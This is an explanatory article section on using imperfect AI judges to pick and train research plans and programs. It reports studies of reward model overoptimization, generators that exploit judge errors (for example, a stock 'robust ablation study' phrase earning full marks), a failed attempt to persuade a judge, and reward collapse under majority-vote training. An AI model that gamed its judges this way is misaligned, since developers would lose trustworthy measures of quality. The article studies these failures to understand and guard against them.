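If research plans average 50 marks for true quality with a standard deviation of 10, the top pick from 100 plans would average about 75 with a perfect judge and 63 with this one. The imperfect judge needs between 550 and 600 plans to match a perfect judge with ten. A simpler formula, N^(1/ρ²), gives 10,000, but Malireddy and Karmakar warn that it holds only for very large N and overstates the number of plans needed at practical sizes.

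Outside this model, correlation is only a rough guide to how much a verifier helps. In one artificial programming task, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 32% of a perfect verifier's gain when choosing among 4,096 programs. Real AI judges with a correlation of about 0.12 achieved 74% of a perfect verifier's gain when choosing among 32 programs, because they were good at picking the top program even though they scored the others inaccurately.

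### Why training can do worse

In the Gaussian model, an imperfect judge slows progress but never reverses it. But real judges make systematic mistakes, and training rewards plans that exploit them. A judge might, for example, give full marks to any plan that mentions a "robust ablation study", even if the study makes no sense. If one plan in 1,000 uses this trick, a developer choosing the best of eight will rarely see it. But if each round of training doubles the odds that a plan uses it, about half the plans will use it after ten rounds. The judge's correlation with true quality on the original plans is therefore a poor guide to its correlation on the new ones.

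Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised a generator against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, while the larger model's rose at first and then fell. The judges were reward models rather than language models with rubrics, but the same pattern has since appeared with other kinds of judge.

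Malireddy and Karmakar reproduced it in a small programming experiment. When they trained a generator against a fixed reward model, the reward model's score rose while the programs' real performance fell by 90%. When they instead updated the reward model with real results from 10% of the programs, performance ended up six times as high as with the fixed one. A weak AI judge became less reliable as it chose among more programs, while a stronger judge stayed much more reliable. Another model tried to persuade the judge to give higher scores and failed, but searching through honestly written programs still turned up ones that the judge overrated.

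Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority vote, and the results were good at first. On two of three training sets, the model did about as well as one trained with correct answers, and its accuracy on separate tests was roughly double that of the original model. On the third, it reached 75% of the final performance of a model trained with correct answers before it collapsed into writing nearly random text followed by a stock answer.

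The collapse happened because training rewarded agreement whether or not the answer was right. If a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30%, the wrong answer usually wins the vote and earns the reward. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when to stop training. This works well in mathematics but is harder for research plans, whose outcomes may take months to learn.

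In Goel and colleagues' study, the judge was a frozen copy of the generator, and giving it a rubric did not keep its marks reliable throughout training. The marks kept rising, but after about 120 steps Claude Sonnet 4's assessments no longer showed the same improvement. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have led the weaker judge to overrate them. The researchers used the model from step 100.

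One of the seven guidelines required plans to be efficient in cost and effort. The frozen copy rated the plans as more efficient as training went on, but Claude rated them as less efficient. The experts also usually found the original model's plans more feasible than the trained model's. The judge had the right principle in its prompt but could not apply it well, and training rewarded its mistakes. Goel and colleagues detected the problem by checking with a stronger model, but they note that the developer of the most capable model would need human experts instead.
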